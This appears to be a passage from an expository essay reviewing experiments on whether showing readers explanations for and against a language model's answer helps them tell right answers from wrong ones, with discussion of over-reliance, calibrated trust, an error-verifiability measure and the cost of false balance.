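A program that can't decide between two explanations can show both to the person who asked. Human judges became more accurate in Carro and colleagues' debates, but they read several speeches about a single question. Language-model users normally see an answer and some reasons for it. Researchers have tested whether people judge the answer better when they also see reasons against it.

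### An early test with ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers each judge 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool others, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

The study had five groups of sixteen crowdworkers. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The last group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) had the ten paragraphs in its prompt, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table gives the share of claims that people judged correctly.

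| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| One explanation and the paragraphs | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Over all the claims, people shown one explanation were about as accurate as people shown the paragraphs (74% and 73%), and they took 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53. But they over-relied on ChatGPT, accepting its verdict even when it was wrong, and on those claims they did worse than people with no help. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

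Showing both sides raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right. Both changes were statistically significant. The gain and loss would balance if 40% of verdicts were wrong (21 × 0.4 = 14 × 0.6). ChatGPT was wrong 22% of the time, so showing both sides reduced the number of correct judgements overall.

Showing both sides could still be the better choice if being misled by a wrong explanation does more harm than doubting a right one. The harm would have to be about 2.4 times as great if 22% of verdicts are wrong, and about 22 times as great if 3% are wrong. Even then, people did about as well with the Wikipedia paragraphs as with the paired explanations where ChatGPT was wrong, and somewhat better where it was right.

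People shown both explanations based 42% of their judgements on which side seemed stronger, which gives the right answer only if the true side is more convincing. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins, the explanation in favour repeated that he ranks third and the one against correctly ranked him fifth, but some readers believed the first. In another 27% of judgements, people noticed that both explanations supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes wrote that a claim was true when the prompt asked why it was false, the same mistake that gave G-Defense's classifier a clue.

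These results are now mainly of historical interest. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes, so readers would lose that clue, but the model's own verdict would also be right more often.

### Answers that readers cannot check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, using problems that participants could follow but mostly not solve. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random.

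There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only R1's answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text R1 wrote while working towards the answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini. The last two groups saw reasons that DeepSeek V3 wrote after R1 had answered. One of these groups saw reasons why the answer was correct, and the other saw reasons why it might be correct and why it might not.

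| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw reasons on both sides. After adjusting for differences between people and between problems, this difference was statistically significant compared with one-sided reasons (p = 0.017) but not compared with the answer alone (p = 0.156). People also made more correct judgements with reasons on both sides than with the answer alone. That difference was significant in the adjusted analysis (p = 0.032), but the 95% interval for the unadjusted gain of 7.3 points includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0). With about 200 judgements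 per group, the study is too small to establish whether effects of this size are real.

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the paired reasons improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers of the reasoning trace accepted right answers 21.0 points more often than wrong ones, and readers of the paired reasons 20.8 points more often. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The paired reasons made people more cautious than the trace did about both right and wrong answers.

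The effect also seemed to depend on how well people knew the problem. Those who thought they could solve it with more time did best with paired reasons, judging 64.0% of answers correctly, compared with 47.4% when shown only the answer. Those who said they could not solve it did slightly better with the trace (58.9%) than with paired reasons (56.7%). Objections probably help people most when they know enough to check them.

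### Why higher trust is not success

In the same study, people found the one-sided reasons helpful in 83.0% of cases, more often than anything else they saw, but these reasons also led them to accept the most wrong answers. Choosing explanations by reader satisfaction alone would therefore have favored the most misleading ones. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged 55.8% of answers correctly in the first case and 66.7% in the second.

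Galitsky reports that readers' stated trust rose from 0.55 to 0.78 when they received counter-explanations. Opposite results can produce the same average. Suppose 65% of the explanations are sound, about the middle of the range in his test sets. The invented figures below all average 0.78.

| Trust in sound explanations | Trust in faulty explanations | What readers can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.46 | Tell them apart |
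| 0.78 | 0.78 | Not tell them apart |
| 0.70 | 0.93 | Prefer the faulty ones |

Readers' trust is calibrated if it matches the share of explanations that are sound, so whether 0.78 is too high depends on which explanations they rated. If they rated all of the explanations, of which 65% were sound, 0.78 is too high. If they rated only the explanations that had passed the check, 0.78 would be too low, because about 93% of those would be sound, based on the error rates implied by the published results.

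Calibration is also not enough, because a reader who answers 0.65 every time is perfectly calibrated on this mix but cannot tell which explanations to reject. The aim is calibrated reliance, in which people accept sound explanations, reject faulty ones and are confident to the right degree.

To show that counter-explanations raise readers' trust in sound explanations and lower it in faulty ones, an experiment would need experts to decide beforehand which explanations are sound. It would then randomly assign readers to see the explanations with or without counter-explanations, and record whether they accept each explanation and how confident they are. It would have to report the results separately for sound and faulty explanations. The share of faulty explanations should also be close to the share in ordinary use, because readers who see an error in every third explanation may become more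 suspicious than usual.

An experiment that shows people the arguments on both sides should ask them to judge the explanation as well as the answer. Si and colleagues asked participants whether a claim was true, and Palod and colleagues asked whether an answer was correct. Both studies therefore counted it as a success when a reader accepted a right answer for a wrong reason, which is the case Galitsky designed his method to catch.

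### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure that rewards an explanation for helping readers judge the answer, whichever way the judgement should go. They call this property error verifiability. A rater, who may be a person or a model, first judges whether an answer is correct without seeing the explanation. The same rater or another one then judges it with the explanation. The first judgement divides the answers into four groups:

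- wrong answers that the rater accepted (FP)
- wrong answers that the rater rejected (TN)
- right answers that the rater rejected (FN)
- right answers that the rater accepted (TP)

For each group, v is the share of answers judged correctly with the explanation, and the score is the average:

v_bal = ¼ × (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

A rater who accepts everything after reading the explanations scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. A rater who ignores the explanations and repeats the first judgement also scores (0 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Explanations score higher only if they correct more mistaken judgements than they cause.

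DeepSeek-V3's explanations on school mathematics scored 0.569, the mean of 0.073, 0.263, 0.950 and 0.991. Raters recognised nearly all the right answers but caught only 7% of the wrong answers they had previously accepted. Older, weaker models scored between 0.760 and 0.804 on the same test. Zhu and colleagues infer that better models often write explanations that make errors harder to see. The errors themselves may also have been harder to spot, because only about 4% of DeepSeek-V3's answers were wrong and the errors a strong model still makes are likely to be the harder ones. Better models do not always score lower. On competition mathematics, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest score of the seven models, 0.833.

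Three small models served as raters for these scores. To see whether people would judge similarly, the researchers had 19 undergraduates assess 40 answers to competition problems. The students judged 83.6% correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% with the explanation, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. They had to pass a mathematics test to take part, so many could presumably solve the problems themselves, and an explanation may add little for such readers.

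Zhu and colleagues then rewrote small models' explanations while keeping the answers fixed. Changing the style did not reliably help. Numbered steps, formal wording and shorter text all lowered the scores on school mathematics by up to 0.080. Expressing doubt where the model was least confident did little better than expressing it everywhere, and the gains were mostly below 0.02.

Two methods that added information worked better. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares the explanation with other attempts at the same problem and rewrites it to show which steps are doubtful. This raised scores on mathematics by 0.024 to 0.083 but did not consistently raise them on factual questions. In oracle-rephrase, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) checks each claim, and the rewritten explanation has a note beside any claim the stronger model found false or could not verify. This raised scores on factual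 questions by 0.026 to 0.086.

Both results support telling readers where an explanation may be wrong instead of making it sound less certain. However, the raters were models, and people may respond differently to the notes. Some of the second method's gain may also come from raters following the stronger model's notes uncritically. Attaching some notes to claims they weren't written about would test this. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study of people by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

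### Reading time, false balance and needless doubt

Reading a second side takes time. Palod and colleagues allowed up to 250 words for each side, so showing both could double the length of the reasons. At around 240 words a minute, an extra 250 words adds about a minute per answer, or 17 hours for a thousand answers, and technical arguments take longer. In the ChatGPT study, adding an explanation to the Wikipedia paragraphs raised the time per claim only from 2.5 to 2.7 minutes, but did not make people significantly more accurate.

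Showing reasons for and against an answer can also create false balance, in which the two sides look equally strong because they get equal space. One of the exam problems is an integral, which R1 correctly evaluates as π²/4 − 2. The argument against this answer is that a symmetry rule "might be misapplied" and that the result would be π²/4 + 2 if someone computed one part as −1 instead of its correct value, 1. These are mistakes someone could make, but neither objection shows an error in R1's answer. Someone who can't do the integral can see only that the two paragraphs are similar in length.

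The prompt caused this by requiring reasons why the answer might be wrong, whether or not there were any. People in the 1980 experiment by Koriat and colleagues had to find their own objections, and could notice how hard that was. A reader who is given a finished objection can't tell how hard it was to find. A better prompt would require the model to identify the step each objection is about, and would let it give no objection. In the dead computer example, once tests have ruled out a loose cable, the program should say so instead of giving the cable as much space as before.

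Doubt about correct answers matters more as models improve. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right and people accept answers at the rates that Palod and colleagues measured. With one-sided reasons, they would accept 666 right answers and 58 wrong ones. With paired reasons, they would accept 609 right and 47 wrong, which is 11 fewer wrong answers but also 57 fewer right ones. This estimate is rough because the difference on right answers was not statistically significant, and because people who know that a model is usually right would probably accept more of its answers.

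A program could limit all these drawbacks by showing objections only when an automatic check has flagged the explanation. Si and colleagues similarly suggest showing the explanation when it is probably right and the source passages when it is probably wrong. But when errors are rare, most flags can be false alarms, so the program should also show readers how often its flags are wrong.
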